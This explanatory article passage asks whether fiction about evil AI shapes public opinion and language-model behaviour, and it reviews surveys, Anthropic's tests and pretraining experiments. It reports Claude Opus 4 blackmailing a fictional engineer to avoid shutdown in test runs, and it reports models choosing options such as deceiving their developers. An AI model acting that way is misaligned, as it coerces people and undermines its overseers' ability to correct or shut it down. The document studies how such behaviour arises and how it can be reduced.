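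The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, worked with Cave and Dihal's research centre on a 2018 report about AI narratives. The report warned that popular stories dwell on human-looking robots and on extreme hopes and fears, which could distort public debate and draw attention away from less dramatic problems. The worry is reasonable, but the report relied mainly on workshops and existing research, so it did not measure how large the effect is.

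Evidence on whether such films shape public opinion is mixed. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) studied American attitudes to weapons that choose their own targets. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI opposed such weapons more strongly, but this is only a correlation, and people who already fear killer robots may choose different films. In an experiment, mentioning science fiction in the question did not raise opposition overall.

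Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the Royal Society's worry in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. News headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments used only headlines, so a two-hour film could have a different effect.

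Older films are also a poor explanation for recent changes in opinion. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. ChatGPT was released during those years, decades after *The Terminator*.

### Do AI models learn to misbehave from these stories?

Language models learn from text that includes film plots, novels and arguments about dangerous AI. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) suggested that this material could help produce the behaviour it describes. If the internet is full of stories about superintelligences that kill everyone, the fear goes, a model in the role of a superintelligence might treat murder as the natural way to continue the story. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*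 describes this fear but rejects it.

The idea that stories about evil AI can influence real AI reached the newspapers in May 2026 because of Anthropic's blackmail tests. In up to 96% of runs of these simulations, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported the claim in similar terms.

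The technical work behind it is more cautious, saying only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters usually do. Safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which hadn't prepared the model to act on its own with tools. In one related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character it had been trained to be.

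The researchers then trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves well. The models misbehaved less often afterward, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. With a large set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, blackmail fell from 65% of runs to 19%, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that other stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A very different remedy also worked. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, misbehaviour on a group of similar tests fell from 22% to about 1%. They did not test whether training a model on extra stories about evil AI made it behave worse.

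Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran that kind of experiment, though with more than fiction. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch on nearly the same text. One got ordinary internet text, and another got that text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including science-fiction villains such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one acceptable choice and one bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice. The extra documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

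| Training text | Scenarios the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, which suggests that ordinary internet text makes models behave worse. The extra documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, raising the rate of wrong choices from 45% to 51%, roughly what a model would get by choosing at random. They had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios.

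The models then went through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model trained on good examples kept its advantage. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. In other versions, which added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the harm lasted.

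The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because its artificial documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. The models were also far weaker than today's best, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting over hours with real tools. Training was too expensive to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

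The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has a stake in the question because its scenario is itself a widely read story about AI killing nearly everyone. Tice and colleagues used a passage from it to write one of their test questions. The AI Futures Project argues that a model's initial training on text matters less than its later training, in which developers reward some answers and strategies over others. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained and not like the Terminator. That is true in ordinary conversations, but the blackmail tests involved the same generation of models, so good behaviour in familiar situations did not guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

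Even if frightening stories do some harm, nobody can withdraw them. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* points out that the internet already contains thousands or millions of stories and discussions about rogue AI, so most of the burden falls on companies, which can filter their models' training data. But filtering would also remove safety research and news that a model might need to understand the risks. Evidence from Tice and colleagues suggests that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, and this approach doesn't require novelists to change their endings.
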